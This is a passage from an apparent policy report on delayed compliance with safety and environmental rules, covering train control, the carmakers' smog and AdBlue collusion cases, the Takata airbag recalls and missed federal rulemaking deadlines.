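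The conditions for more time were looser than they looked. The law let FRA accept a substitute for the advanced trials required of commuter and smaller freight railways, and in the summer of 2018 the agency explained that starting field tests might be enough. One commuter railway qualified by testing 16.5 of the 321 miles it had to equip. The government was also late in explaining this option. A railway representative told GAO that he had not known about it until FRA held a meeting on it that June, about six months before the deadline.

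Progress then slowed for many railways. Of the 42 that the law covered by 2019, 24 were at the same stage in December of that year as in March, and no more had finished since four commuter lines did so in 2018. This measure overstates the standstill, because some railways extended their trials to much more of their track within a stage. When GAO interviewed 12 of the slower railways in early 2020, their main complaints were still software faults and overstretched suppliers. One supplier said it was particularly hard to give late starters the time they needed, because other customers had signed contracts first.

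By then the threat of enforcement was more believable. FRA's head had said he would enforce the 2020 deadline and recommend the maximum fine for any railway that missed it. Enforcement would also do less harm than in 2015, when it might have stopped much of the national network, because the earlier extension had given the largest companies time to complete most of the work. FRA considered eight railways to be at risk of missing the deadline, so enforcing it would have disrupted some local services. Four of the railways GAO interviewed were discussing or making contingency plans, such as suspending some trains or replacing them with buses.

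FRA also relaxed its standard for completion. Some railways could not get software in time to handle trains crossing between companies' tracks, so FRA agreed to count them as complete if staff did part of the work by hand until the software arrived in 2021 or later. The pandemic kept some suppliers' engineers at home, but it also reduced traffic, which freed tracks for testing. When FRA announced completion in December 2020, PTC was protecting trains on the required lines, though some railways still had work to do on their systems.

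### The price of the system and of the delay

In 2009 FRA estimated that PTC would cost more than $10 billion to install and $850 million a year to maintain. By 2018 it put the cost of full implementation at about $14 billion. It valued the accidents that PTC would prevent at $90 million a year, so maintenance alone would cost more than nine times the safety benefit. The accidents that PTC prevents are rare. The Congressional Research Service counted 7,695 deaths on American railways in the ten years to February 2016, 95 per cent of them involving trespassers or level crossings. Seventy-five of those killed were passengers.

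Supporters could also point to FRA's projection that railways might gain $4 billion a year in business benefits a decade after full implementation. Those gains depend on a more advanced design that tracks every train continuously and lets dispatchers fit more trains on a line. The railways chose simpler systems, from which the Congressional Research Service expected little or no business benefit. It attributed that choice partly to the extra cost of the advanced design and partly to the difficulty of meeting the deadlines. A rule with longer deadlines might have produced a more useful system, but it might also have produced nothing for another decade.

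By FRA's estimates, each year of delay saved the railways far more than it cost the public. That is a serious argument for patience and against treating the postponement as a plain failure. But the estimates rely on averages from past accidents, which may be a poor guide to a rare disaster. In 2005 a train took a wrongly set switch and released chlorine gas that killed nine people and forced 5,400 from their homes. A similar leak in a large city could be much worse.

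The most widely quoted toll of the delay comes from the NTSB's chairman, Sumwalt (2018), who told Congress in *The State of Positive Train Control Implementation in the United States* that PTC could have prevented 22 accidents since the 2008 law. Those accidents killed 29 people, injured more than 500 and caused over $190 million in property damage. The count begins seven years before the first deadline, so it includes accidents that happened before any railway was late. Among them is the worst accident he described, in May 2015, when an Amtrak train took a Philadelphia curve at more than twice the speed limit and eight passengers died.

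Two of the fatal accidents Sumwalt named happened after the original 2015 deadline. In December 2017, an Amtrak train on its first regular run over a new route entered a 30-mile-an-hour curve near DuPont, Washington, at about 78 miles an hour, and three passengers died. The line's PTC system was not yet working. In February 2018, another Amtrak train ran through a wrongly set switch at Cayce, South Carolina, and hit a parked freight train, killing the driver and conductor. These five deaths are the clearest example of the harm done by moving the deadline.

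The Cayce collision also shows that installing PTC can be dangerous. Workers had switched off the signals there for upgrades that included preparation for PTC, so trains depended on staff setting every switch correctly by hand. A similar collision happened in Wyoming in 2016, also during work on PTC. The NTSB urged FRA to order trains to slow down where signals were off, and FRA responded by drafting voluntary advice.

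Simpler protection was available for some lines while they waited for positive train control (PTC). In December 2013 a Metro-North train entered a 30-mile-an-hour curve in the Bronx at 82 miles an hour, and four passengers died. Several other railways in the region, including Amtrak, already had older signalling that would have limited the train's speed. FRA ordered Metro-North to add such a control only after the crash, and required a second crew member on watch at certain places until it did. In 2014 and again in 2015 the transportation department asked Congress for the power to require such substitutes on particular lines until PTC was ready.

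## Lobbying and antitrust records

The railways asked Congress for more time in public letters and hearings. Records of such lobbying show what an industry wanted, but not whether its claims were true or whether they changed any votes. Spending figures are a weak guide too. American firms must disclose each quarter how much they spend on lobbying and which issues they raise, but not how much they spend on each issue, so a railway's total can cover taxes and labour law as well as positive train control.

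Comparing many rules would not easily show whether lobbying delays deadlines. Industries tend to lobby hardest against the rules that will cost them most, and those rules are often the hardest to meet. Heavily lobbied deadlines could therefore slip more often even if lobbying had no effect. To isolate its effect, researchers would need cases where lobbying rose or fell for reasons unrelated to the rule.

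Companies can also delay a rule without lobbying, either by spending too little on the technology or by agreeing with rivals that none of them will move first. Research budgets may show low spending but rarely the reason for it. Rivals have to communicate to reach an agreement, and they often leave a record in minutes and letters. Antitrust investigators can demand those documents, so their files are unusually good evidence of deliberate delay.

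### The smog case

In January 1969, after a grand jury investigation, the Justice Department sued the four largest American carmakers and their trade association. The department's lawyers had summarised the evidence in a confidential memorandum, which Congressman Phillip Burton published in 1971. The suit was civil, though Burton said the lawyers had recommended criminal charges. The U.S. Senate Committee on Public Works reprinted the memorandum and the settlement in its 1973 hearing volume. The prosecutors selected the evidence in the memorandum, and it was never tested at trial.

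In 1955 the carmakers agreed to license their emission patents to one another without royalties. If one of them bought a patent for more than $300, any other company that wanted to use it had to share the cost. The lawyers argued that this removed the incentive to invent, because no company could keep a lead or fall behind. In Puller's model, research stops when rivals can copy most of an invention, and under the agreement they could use all of it.

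The lawyers also alleged that the companies had an understanding to announce and install devices only on agreed dates. William Scherer, who managed the trade association's patent department, told the grand jury he believed no company had ever adopted a device on its own. He added that a common date could speed companies up as well as hold them back, because it had pushed some to move before they felt ready.

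The most persuasive example is a simple valve that sends fumes from the crankcase, the lower part of the engine, back to be burned. Those fumes made up about a quarter of a car's pollution. Military vehicles had used the valve to keep out mud since before the Second World War, and in 1959 General Motors found that it also reduced pollution. Carmakers fitted it to 1961 models sold in California but did not fit it nationwide until the 1963 models.

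Internal letters show that General Motors and Ford could have supplied the valve nationwide for 1962. Two smaller companies had agreed to do so, but neither did. International Harvester told the Automobile Manufacturers Association (AMA) that it could equip its trucks "at any date deemed advisable by AMA". The industry's public explanation was that only California had shown a need for the valve. In May 1961 Senator Maurine Neuberger threatened legislation, and an association official then advised companies to act because a federal law otherwise seemed certain. The valve was already in use in California, so technical readiness does not explain the extra wait elsewhere.

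The memorandum also helps explain how, in 1964, the carmakers could so quickly bring exhaust controls forward from 1967 to 1966 models. Ford's management had already told its engineers to be ready for 1966, but an internal Ford document recommended that 1967 "remain our public posture".

Chrysler was the main threat to that position. It had reduced exhaust pollution by adjusting its engines, and it supplied about 1,000 cars with this change to Los Angeles County, which decided to buy only Chryslers wherever possible. Ford's president, Arjay Miller, wrote in February 1964, "I think Chrysler is playing us as suckers." Chrysler then joined the others in promising devices for 1967. In July 1964, a manager at the chemical company Du Pont doubted that Ford and General Motors could hold out until 1967 if California approved Chrysler's system.

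Some of the delay did not require an agreement between carmakers. In 1959 General Motors' scientific director complained internally that the company's effort had been "at a minimal level". In 1962 the Du Pont manager explained that an ambitious research programme was a poor investment for any carmaker, because customers would not pay for cleaner exhaust and a competitor might find a cheaper device that only just satisfied the law. Low spending is therefore weak evidence of a conspiracy, even when it causes the same delay as one.

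The lawyers themselves rejected some of the accusations. They investigated a rumour that General Motors had bought more valves from the supplier TRW in return for slower work on pollution controls, and concluded that rising car sales could explain the increase. They also found too little evidence that carmakers had boycotted outside inventors, because the carmakers' own devices compared well on simplicity, performance and cost. A member of California's pollution board testified that the board was not satisfied with the outside catalysts it approved in 1964. It approved them anyway to force the carmakers to install their own systems.

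The carmakers could also point out that the government itself had encouraged them to work together on pollution devices, as Time's *Autos Cooperation or Conspiracy* reported when the government sued.

### What the settlement changed

The two sides negotiated for eight months, according to the court's opinion in *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Association*, and the judge entered the consent decree on 29 October 1969. The decree, a court order whose terms both sides had agreed to, contained no finding of guilt and no admission by the companies.

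The decree barred the carmakers from agreeing to delay installing pollution-control devices or to restrict publicity about them. They had to leave the 1955 patent agreement and license the patents already covered by it to anyone who asked, without charging royalties of their own. They could no longer exchange confidential information about developing the devices, but they could still share basic research and test methods.

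Another clause barred carmakers from filing a joint statement about whether they could meet a standard, or meet it by a particular date, unless the agency authorised it in writing. The clause was in force during the EPA hearings of 1972 and 1973, where a single statement from the trade association could have hidden the companies' differences over catalysts.

The bans on joint statements and exchanging confidential information were due to expire after ten years unless the government asked the court to continue them. The Justice Department and the carmakers agreed to let them lapse, but a judge withdrew his approval in November 1981 because the parties had not followed the legally required procedure (Environmental Law Reporter, *United States v. Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association of the United States, Inc*, 1982). A year later the court entered a *Modified Final Judgment* (1982), again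 by consent and without hearing testimony.

Burton objected that the settlement denied the public an open trial and made later lawsuits harder to win. The settlement also left the length of the delay unmeasured. In the private lawsuits decided as *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution*, the plaintiffs conceded that proof of any specific delay was not at issue. The documents make coordination look likely, but they do not show how much sooner clean cars would have arrived without it.

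### Small tanks in German diesels

Four decades later, an antitrust case in Europe showed how companies might weaken a rule without changing its official date. In 2007 the EU announced that it would cut the nitrogen oxide limit for diesel cars from 0.18 to 0.08 grams per kilometre. The new limit took effect in September 2014 for newly approved models and a year later for all new cars.

Larger diesels relied mainly on a system that sprays a urea solution, sold as AdBlue, into the exhaust to turn nitrogen oxides into nitrogen and water. Using more solution removes more pollution but requires a bigger tank, which takes up boot space. Carmakers also wanted the tank to last until the annual service, so a car with a small tank had to use less solution per kilometre.

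In July 2021 the European Commission ruled that Daimler, BMW and Volkswagen had formed a cartel. The Commission's letter on *Case AT.40178* (2021) dates the conduct from June 2009 to October 2014. The companies had agreed on the size of AdBlue tanks and how far cars should travel between refills, and had reached a common estimate of average AdBlue use, according to the emissions news site DieselNet. It was the first EU cartel ban based only on a restriction of technical development, with no price-fixing. The Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen a total of €875 million, according to DW's *EU fines German carmakers over alleged cartel activities* (2021). Daimler paid nothing because it was the first to report the cartel.

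According to CleanTechnica's *European Commission Fines Car Manufacturers €875 Million For Antitrust Violations*, the Commission objected that the companies had stopped competing to clean exhaust better than the law required, but it did not decide whether their cars met the legal limits. The Commission also dropped a charge about particle filters for petrol cars because it had insufficient evidence, according to the law firm Ashurst's *The car emission cleaning cartel*. BMW replied in *Antitrust investigation against automotive manufacturers* that its tanks had always been much larger than the agreed sizes and that the Commission had recognised this. The ruling therefore shows that the companies had an agreement, but not how much extra pollution it caused.

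In *Colluding against Environmental Regulation*, Alé-Chilet, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried to estimate that effect by combining data on sales, prices and tank sizes from seven European countries between 2007 and 2018 with on-road emission tests. The average AdBlue tank held about 16 litres, but they calculated that cars needed about 30 to stay within the limit on the road. Of 84 diesel models with AdBlue systems in the road tests, about three-quarters exceeded the limit, and the average model emitted three times the limit.

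They then asked why the companies would coordinate at all, since a carmaker that fitted small tanks alone would have gained customers from rivals with less boot space. If the companies joined the agreement voluntarily, joining must have paid at least as well as competing normally. Competing normally must in turn have paid at least as well as cheating alone, or a company would have cheated without an agreement. Putting the two together gives:

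expected penalty alone − expected penalty together ≥ profit alone − profit together

The profits here are before penalties, which include fines, lawsuits and lost reputation. A company earns more by cheating alone than by cheating alongside its rivals, because rivals that comply sell less attractive cars. The right-hand side is therefore positive, and cheating together must have lowered the expected penalties by at least that amount, which the researchers estimate at €69 million to €345 million for the three companies combined.

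The researchers suggest several reasons why joint cheating might be safer than cheating alone. If a company's rivals are caught too, customers cannot switch to an untainted one. In a simulated scandal, this reduced each company's losses by 22 to 43 per cent. A company that is also cheating has less reason to report its competitors. A small tank looks suspicious only if other companies' tanks are large. National authorities enforced the limit, and Germany may have been reluctant to punish an industry that employs 11 per cent of its manufacturing workers. With only one cartel to study, the researchers could not tell which of these reasons mattered most.

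The estimated harm depends on what the companies would have done without the agreement.

| Estimated effect of the agreement, in € billion | If the three had matched other carmakers' AdBlue use | If all carmakers had met the limit on the road |
|---|---|---|
| Profits of the three companies | +0.20 | +0.41 |
| Profits of other carmakers | −0.11 | −0.07 |
| Benefit to car buyers | +0.52 | +1.97 |
| Health damage from nitrogen oxides | −2.18 | −7.89 |
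| Net effect | −1.57 | −5.57 |

The lower estimate is easier to defend. Carmakers outside the cartel also fitted tanks that were too small, so the agreement may not have caused the industry's failure to comply. The higher estimate assumes that the other companies followed the cartel's lead and would otherwise have complied. The researchers also count a car as compliant only if it met the limit on real roads, whereas the official test at the time took place in a laboratory. Even so, the three companies used more AdBlue per litre of fuel once the EU introduced a more realistic test, which suggests they could have cleaned the exhaust better earlier.

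The fines were larger than the three companies' estimated gain, so the agreement would not have been worthwhile if they had expected to be caught. They apparently did not expect to be, since they kept written notes of their coordination. Alé-Chilet and colleagues treated the emission limit as fixed and did not study lobbying over it, although they mention that German politicians had openly tried to delay and weaken EU emission rules.

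### When a warning is true

Companies reply that officials need their warnings because no one else knows what their factories can do. The smog documents partly support this claim. In 1965 John Caplan, a General Motors manager, admitted privately that California's approval of rival devices had apparently moved the date from 1967 to 1966. But he noted that this was possible only because the state exempted many combinations of engine and gearbox. The 1967 date may therefore have been realistic for the full range of cars, even though companies could equip some of them a year earlier. Officials can find such differences by asking for a date for each model.

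A list of real problems can still mislead if nobody has looked for solutions. When the trade association's members were considering the crankcase valve for all American cars, a General Motors engineer remarked that they were "specifically looking for problems that will justify a negative decision". Even if every problem they found was real, the list would have been little help in judging whether the date was achievable.

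Internal plans are a better check, but they can still be misread. A cautious company may prepare for an early date that it doubts it can meet, so Ford's internal target of 1966 does not prove that its public promise of 1967 was dishonest. The recommendation to keep 1967 as a "public posture" is stronger evidence against Ford, because it shows that the company was managing what officials believed.

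It also helps to check whether a company's account changes when its incentives do. The carmakers changed their date for exhaust controls as soon as outside suppliers threatened them. The railways were more consistent, since some still reported supplier problems in 2020, when the regulator could no longer extend their deadline.

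## Repair data: vehicle recalls

Recalls are useful for studying deadlines because carmakers regularly report how many vehicles they have repaired. A carmaker can stop selling new cars that don't meet a rule, but recalled cars already belong to other people. The carmaker must warn the owners and offer a free remedy, and it can repair a car only if replacement parts exist, a dealer has time to fit them and the owner brings the car in.

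### What a carmaker owes

An American carmaker that finds a safety defect has five working days to report it to NHTSA. Within 60 days of that report, it must mail a letter to every registered owner it can reasonably trace, even if it has no replacement part yet, according to NHTSA's *Improving Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2026), a report to Congress. The law requires a remedy within a reasonable time but sets no general deadline for finishing repairs. NHTSA cannot make owners bring their cars in. Dealers may not sell a new car with an outstanding recall, but they may sell a used one.

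Vehicle recalls that began between 2012 and 2022 and had at least five quarters of reports had an average completion rate of 65.8 per cent. For vehicles up to three years old, the rate is usually about 87 per cent. NHTSA calls age the main reason for low completion, since older cars change hands more often and their owners rarely visit the brand's own dealers. A rate of 75 per cent could therefore be poor for a recall of new cars but excellent for a recall of old ones.

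NHTSA can order a faster recall if it finds that delay would create a risk of serious injury or death, that new sources of parts could speed up the work, and that the company is otherwise unlikely to finish within a reasonable time. In November 2015 NHTSA made all three findings about airbags from the Japanese supplier Takata.

### Faulty inflators and a schedule for replacing them

An airbag inflator is a metal canister of propellant, which burns in a crash and fills the bag with gas. Takata used ammonium nitrate, which degrades after years of heat and humidity and can then burn so fast that the canister bursts. *The State of the Takata Airbag Recalls* (Buretta, 2017) describes victims injured by the flying metal, some of them after minor collisions. NHTSA had chosen Buretta as independent monitor of the recalls, and Takata paid for his work.

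Honda began the first recall of Takata airbag inflators in November 2008, when the fault seemed to come from one press at one factory. By November 2015 the recalls covered about 23 million inflators in the United States, and they eventually reached about 67 million, in vehicles from 19 manufacturers.

Nobody could make that many replacement inflators quickly. Takata alone would have needed at least 27 months to replace the first 23 million, even if it had sent every part to the United States, according to NHTSA's *Coordinated Remedy Order With Annex A* (2015). By October 2015, other suppliers were already providing about 70 per cent of the inflators in Takata's repair kits. But an inflator made for one model rarely fitted another, so suppliers had to set up and test new production lines.

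The order therefore ranked vehicles by risk, based on the age of the inflators, the local humidity and whether the inflators were in front of the driver, the passenger or both. It gave carmakers one deadline for having enough parts and another for finishing repairs. NHTSA's *Third Amendment to the Coordinated Remedy Order With Annex A* (2016) extended the schedule to later recalls.

| Priority group | Vehicles | Enough parts by | All repaired by |
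|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | Recalled in 2015, highest risk first | 31 March to 31 December 2016 | 31 December 2017 |
| 4 to 6 | Recalled in early 2016, highest risk first | 31 March to 30 September 2017 | 30 September 2019 to 31 March 2020 |
| 7 to 10 | Recalled from 2017 to 2019 | 31 December 2017 to 31 March 2019 | 30 June 2020 to 30 September 2021 |
| 11 and 12 | Already fitted with a temporary replacement | 31 March and 30 September 2020 | 30 September 2022 and 31 March 2023 |

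From Group 4 onwards, the amendment also set quarterly milestones. A carmaker had to aim to repair 15 per cent of a group's vehicles by the end of the first quarter after the parts date, 60 per cent by the fourth, 80 per cent by the sixth and all of them by the tenth. It could not push these milestones back by starting repairs late, and it kept the same dates if it started early.

The first order required a "sufficient supply" of parts but set no number, and some carmakers told NHTSA they did not know how many that meant. Others said privately that they had enough parts but did not update the public website where owners could check. The amendment required a responsible officer of each company to swear to the number of parts dealers could get within 48 hours. A company that needed more time had to apply under oath at least 45 days before the parts deadline and list the steps it was taking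 to find supplies.

### What happened when the dates arrived

BMW received an extension in March 2016 after replacement parts failed tests, and General Motors, Ford and Daimler Vans received theirs that September. But by November 2017, Buretta judged that supply problems had largely disappeared.

That month, Krisher reported for the Associated Press that carmakers had replaced 43 per cent of the recalled inflators and were only about halfway to their end-of-year target for the most dangerous ones. None of the 12 carmakers with vehicles in Groups 1 to 3 met that target. More than 7 million of the nearly 20 million inflators due for repair by the end of the year were still in cars, according to SupplyChainBrain's *U.S. Regulators Slam Low Takata Air Bag Recall Rate by Carmakers* (2018).

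In May 2018 NHTSA's deputy administrator, Heidi King, wrote to the 12 companies to ask for meetings about their plans. The order called the date a "target deadline" and set no automatic charge for missing it, so NHTSA would have had to decide to go to court or seek some other remedy.

Repairs continued after the deadline, according to the monitor's later reports. *Update on the State of the Takata Airbag Recalls* (Buretta, 2018) covers the first year after the deadline, and Buretta published further updates in January and December 2020.

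| Date | Groups 1 to 3 | Wider recall |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2017 | Less than 65 per cent complete | 43 per cent of inflators replaced, as reported in November |
| Late 2018 | Unrepaired inflators halved in a year | 16.7 million unrepaired |
| January 2020 | Up about 7 percentage points in a year | Groups 4 to 10 up 13 points; 15.9 million unrepaired |
| December 2020 | More than 80 per cent complete | Groups 1 to 10 at 79 per cent; over 11 million unrepaired |

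By December 2020 the final dates for Groups 4 to 8 had passed as well. The figures also left out about 6 million General Motors vehicles whose recall had not started. GM had asked NHTSA to rule that the defect was inconsequential, and NHTSA did not refuse until November 2020.

Old inflators become more dangerous each year, so delaying repairs increases the danger to drivers and passengers. NHTSA had confirmed 28 American deaths by September 2024, according to Carrier Management (2024). The most recently confirmed death was of a driver killed in Alabama in 2018. That death took about six years to enter the count, so the total for recent years may still rise. In February 2026 Fiat Chrysler's American company, FCA US, told the owners of about 225,000 unrepaired vehicles not to drive them, as reported in CollisionWeek's *FCA Issues ‘Do Not Drive’ Warning for 225,000 Vehicles* (2026).

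The shortage of parts explains much of the slow start, but not the millions of cars still unrepaired after the shortage eased. Carmakers working under the same order got very different results. By December 2020, thirteen had completed at least 70 per cent of their repairs, seven at least 80 per cent and only one more than 90 per cent, according to NHTSA's *State of Takata Air Bag Recalls* (2021). Companies that kept searching several sources for owners' current addresses had completion rates 23 percentage points higher than the rest in Groups 1 to 3 in 2018.

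Carmakers also barely used some effective methods. Owners liked mobile repair, in which a technician comes to the car, but it accounted for less than 0.4 per cent of completed repairs by January 2020. Buretta (2020), in *Update on the State of the Takata Airbag Recalls*, found that demand exceeded supply where companies offered it, and that it could reach at most a fifth of the remaining owners. He attributed low completion partly to carmakers' habit of piloting such methods without taking them nationwide. This is understandable, because carmakers pay for each extra repair but pay nothing for an unrepaired car unless the inflator explodes or a regulator acts.

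### Fines for late recalls

NHTSA has imposed large penalties over recalls, mostly for reporting defects late or handling recalls badly. It normally uses a consent order, in which the company accepts a penalty and a list of tasks. Fiat Chrysler agreed to $105 million in July 2015, Takata to as much as $200 million that November and BMW to $40 million in December. Ford agreed to $165 million in 2024 over a late recall of faulty rear-view cameras.

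The announced penalties were larger than what the companies had to pay at once. Takata owed $70 million in cash, and would owe the other $130 million only if it broke the agreement or further violations were discovered. BMW owed $10 million in cash, had to spend another $10 million on improvements, and would owe the remaining $20 million if it failed to comply. These deferred sums give a company a reason to comply, but an official must first establish a breach, and the amounts do not rise with each unrepaired car.

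The orders did require some work to raise completion rates, but a company could do all of it and still leave a third of its cars unrepaired. NHTSA made Fiat Chrysler test better ways of notifying owners, and made BMW train dealers not to sell cars with outstanding recalls.

### A price for every missing percentage point

Volkswagen faced a different kind of penalty after it admitted fitting American diesel cars with software that cheated emission tests. A federal court approved a settlement in October 2016 that covered about 475,000 cars with 2.0-litre engines. Volkswagen had to take at least 85 per cent of them off the road or modify them to cut their emissions by 30 June 2019. It would owe a fund for reducing nitrogen oxide pollution $85 million for every percentage point it fell short, and a further $13.5 million for every point it fell short in California. Volkswagen met the target, so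 it owed neither payment.

One percentage point was about 4,750 cars, so the national charge came to roughly $18,000 per missing car. That made it worth spending a lot on phone calls, letters and home visits to find one more owner.

This automatic penalty depended only on a count of cars, so nobody had to prove that Volkswagen had been lazy or dishonest. Collecting it would also have done the public little harm, unlike halting trains in 2016.

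The 85 per cent target also allowed for owners who could not be found or would not take part. The Takata order required 100 per cent, although carmakers could exclude old cars that had apparently left the road. It is hard to tell which companies tried when all of them are certain to miss the target.

But Volkswagen also gave owners a strong financial incentive to take part. They could sell their cars back at their value before the scandal or have them modified free of charge, and either way Volkswagen paid them at least $5,100 more. Takata owners had to give up part of a day for a repair and received no payment. The diesel cars were also fairly new, from model years 2009 to 2015, whereas more than three-quarters of the vehicles under the Takata recalls in 2017 were over ten years old. Volkswagen might therefore have reached 85 per cent without the penalty. Its result shows that a company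 can meet such a target, but not how much the penalty contributed.

### Reading a completion rate

Publicity can raise completion rates faster than a schedule can. After Ford told owners of certain 2006 Rangers to stop driving them, the repair rate for the recalled 2006 Rangers rose from 6 per cent in January 2018 to 82 per cent by October, according to Lincoln Daily News' *Automakers boost Takata air bag recall completion rates*. Letters from state motor vehicle departments also produced repair rates two to three times those from carmakers' letters alone, probably because owners trusted them more.

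Payments to other businesses have also helped. When independent garages told customers about a Takata recall, 46 per cent of those customers got the repair if the carmaker paid the garage for it. Without the payment, the figure was 25 per cent, even at companies that otherwise ran thorough recall campaigns. The two figures come from different companies' programmes, so other differences between them may explain some of the gap.

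The best evidence that the Takata programme as a whole worked is a comparison with other recalls of similarly old vehicles. *Update on the State of the Takata Airbag Recalls* (Buretta, December 2020) reported that completion rates after 18 months were 120 to 200 per cent higher in the Takata recalls. However, besides deadlines, the Takata recalls had a monitor, national news coverage and much more outreach. Buretta was also judging a programme he had helped to shape.

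Comparing the priority groups does not isolate the effect of the deadlines either, because NHTSA gave the earliest deadlines to the most dangerous cars, which were usually the oldest and the hardest to find. A fair test would give similar cars different deadlines and keep everything else the same, but no safety regulator is likely to do that when the airbags could explode.

The number of unrepaired inflators fell partly because companies classified some cars as scrapped, stolen, exported or otherwise unreachable. Temporary replacements also counted as repairs, although those cars would need another inflator later. The transportation department's inspector general concluded in 2018 that NHTSA did not verify the completion rates that carmakers reported, although it had the power to do so. A regulator charging companies by the percentage point would have to check those rates, because each point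 would change the amount owed.

Even accurate repair data don't show whether a car went unrepaired because the carmaker did too little or because the owner ignored repeated letters. Australia pressured owners directly by temporarily banning the registration of unrepaired cars, and it reached a completion rate of 99.9 per cent for the affected vehicles, according to NHTSA. American carmakers had no such power, so a penalty for every unrepaired car would have punished them partly for their customers' choices.

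## Counts of missed government deadlines

Carmakers often can't start complying with a new safety law until the government acts. Many laws order an agency to write a rule by a certain date, and firms don't learn what to build, or by when, until the agency issues that rule. Railways waiting for radio approvals and AI developers waiting for European standards had similar problems. If agencies are usually late, some of the delay that looks like industry's fault started with them.

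### Where the figure of 1,400 comes from

*Self-Imposed Agency Deadlines* (Mastrodimos, 2023) reports that US federal agencies missed more than 1,400 statutory deadlines between 1995 and 2014. The figure comes from *Federal Agency Compliance with Congressional Regulatory Deadlines* (Atherley, 2015), a study for the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited government. Atherley used the Unified Agenda, a regular public list of the rules agencies are working on. It contained more than 4,320 statutory deadlines, but only 2,684 entries had enough reliable information to show whether the agency was on time. Agencies met 47.4 per cent of those deadlines, so they missed about 1,410.

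People have not always repeated the number accurately. Kosar (2015), in *Federal Agencies Missed 1,400 Regulatory Deadlines*, gave the period as ten years instead of twenty. Atherley's own conclusion gives "nearly 1,300" and does not explain the difference. The deadlines he had to leave out matter more, because agencies could have missed anywhere from about a third of the full list, if they met all the omitted deadlines, to about 70 per cent, if they met none.

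An agency's record also depends on which deadlines are counted. Atherley found that EPA met 64.5 per cent of its deadlines, the best record of the ten agencies with the most deadlines. The transportation department, which includes the road and rail regulators, met only about 40 per cent. But Wu (2025), in *Statutory Deadlines for Agency Regulation*, cites a 2005 GAO audit in which EPA was late on 256 of the 338 actions that the Clean Air Act required. Both EPA figures can be right because they cover different duties and years.

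A miss rate also gives every deadline the same weight, regardless of its subject or the length of the delay. *Compelling Compliance* (Sylvester, 2024) describes a 2005 law that, from May 2008, barred federal agencies from accepting substandard driving licences, for example at airports. By the end of 2022, officials had postponed enforcement to May 2025. A simple count would record this 17-year delay as one miss, the same as a delay of a week.

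### Faster, but still late

Deadlines seem to speed up rulemaking a little. *Deadlines in Administrative Law* (Gersen and O'Connell, 2008) compared rules with and without deadlines and found a modest effect, which Wu puts at around 100 days on average. But agencies still finished rules an average of 386 days after the deadline, and 508 days for the most significant rules.

The true effect could be larger than 100 days, because Congress tends to set deadlines for important rules, which may take longer anyway. It could also be smaller if the same politicians who set a deadline press the agency in other ways. MacDonald and McGrath (2019), in *A Race for the Regs*, found that Congress sets more deadlines when one party controls both Congress and the presidency. Agencies also finish rules faster in those periods, and faster still when there is a deadline.

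Lavertu and Yackee (2014), in *Regulatory Delay and Rulemaking Deadlines*, studied how well agencies forecast their own finishing dates. According to Atherley's summary, agencies under a deadline announce over-optimistic dates and then miss them more often. This need not contradict Gersen and O'Connell, since a rule can arrive earlier than it would have without a deadline and still miss an unrealistic forecast. But for a carmaker planning a production line, a bad forecast may do more harm than extra months of waiting for the rule.

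The evidence on the quality of rules is more worrying, though less direct. Gersen and O'Connell found that agencies under a deadline more often issue interim final rules, which can take effect before the public has commented. Atherley also cites research that links deadlines to poorer economic analysis. He counts an interim final rule as a deadline met, so an agency can improve its record by skipping consultation that might have exposed a bad rule. Haste can also cause delay later, because courts send faulty rules back. This delayed NHTSA's airbag rule in 1972, when judges found its test procedures too subjective.

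### What a court can do

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 lets federal courts "compel agency action unlawfully withheld or unreasonably delayed". Courts disagree about when they must do so. According to Sylvester, the Tenth Circuit orders an agency to act whenever it has missed a date set by statute. The D.C. Circuit, which hears many of the cases about federal rules, treats the missed date as one factor among several, including the danger to health and the agency's other priorities. Either court can order an agency to issue a rule but cannot write the rule itself. Judges can fine officials who defy their orders but very rarely do so.

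Agencies take dates set by courts more seriously than dates set by Congress. Atherley counted just under 600 court deadlines, and agencies met nearly 80 per cent of them. But more than 500 applied to EPA and the Interior Department, which have long experience of lawsuits over deadlines. Some of the dates come from settlements, in which the agency helps choose a date it can meet.

In one of Atherley's examples, a safety rule took almost 13 years from the first request to the final version. In 1993 a union and the consumer group Public Citizen asked the workplace-safety regulator to limit exposure to hexavalent chromium, a hazardous industrial chemical. They sued in 1997 and lost. A second lawsuit succeeded in 2002, and the two sides agreed on a timetable for a final rule by February 2006, which the regulator met.

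Firms take time to comply even after a successful lawsuit forces an agency to act. If the agency has not yet proposed a rule, it must draft one, and finishing a proposed rule takes another 500 to 600 days on average. Firms then need time to redesign products and order tools, which the lawsuit does not shorten, and they may challenge the rule in court.

Congress can enforce a deadline without the courts by using a "hammer", a consequence that takes effect automatically if the agency is late. Wu's examples include a 1984 law that would make certain ways of disposing of hazardous waste illegal unless EPA issued rules in time, and a 1990 law that would make the food regulator's proposed labelling rules final if it missed its deadline. The waste hammer was well designed because it gave companies that wanted to keep using those methods a reason to want EPA to finish. But a ban on selling cars until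 NHTSA wrote a rule would be no more believable than the threat to stop the trains in 2016. The labelling hammer is milder, but it works only if the agency has already proposed something usable.

Wu prefers to reward agencies that issue rules on time by having courts review those rules less strictly. Courts seldom do this now. Among 103 federal appeals cases that mentioned a statutory deadline and this type of review, Wu found only two that suggested judges might be more lenient. The drawback is that more bad rules would survive, and Wu accepts that the idea may never suit an agency that strongly disagrees with Congress.

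### Two rules for new cars

NHTSA missed the date for both of these rules, but for different reasons.

| | Rear visibility | Impaired driving |
|---|---|---|
| Law passed | February 2008 | November 2021 |
| Final rule due | 28 February 2011 | 15 November 2024 |
| Final rule issued | 31 March 2014 | Not issued |
| Deaths in the relevant crashes | About 210 a year | 12,429 in 2023 |
| Estimated lives saved once every car complies | 58 to 69 a year | More than 9,400 a year |
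| All new cars must comply | From May 2018 | No date |

The 2008 law followed a campaign by parents whose children had died under reversing cars. It required the transportation secretary to expand the area that drivers must be able to see behind them, but let him set a new date if he explained the delay to Congress. In December 2010 NHTSA proposed a rule that in practice required a camera. Secretary Ray LaHood then postponed the final rule four times, saying his department needed more research and analysis. Cost may have mattered as much, because NHTSA expected the cameras to cost about $2 billion a year or more. The White House budget office also spent more than a year reviewing a draft of the final rule.

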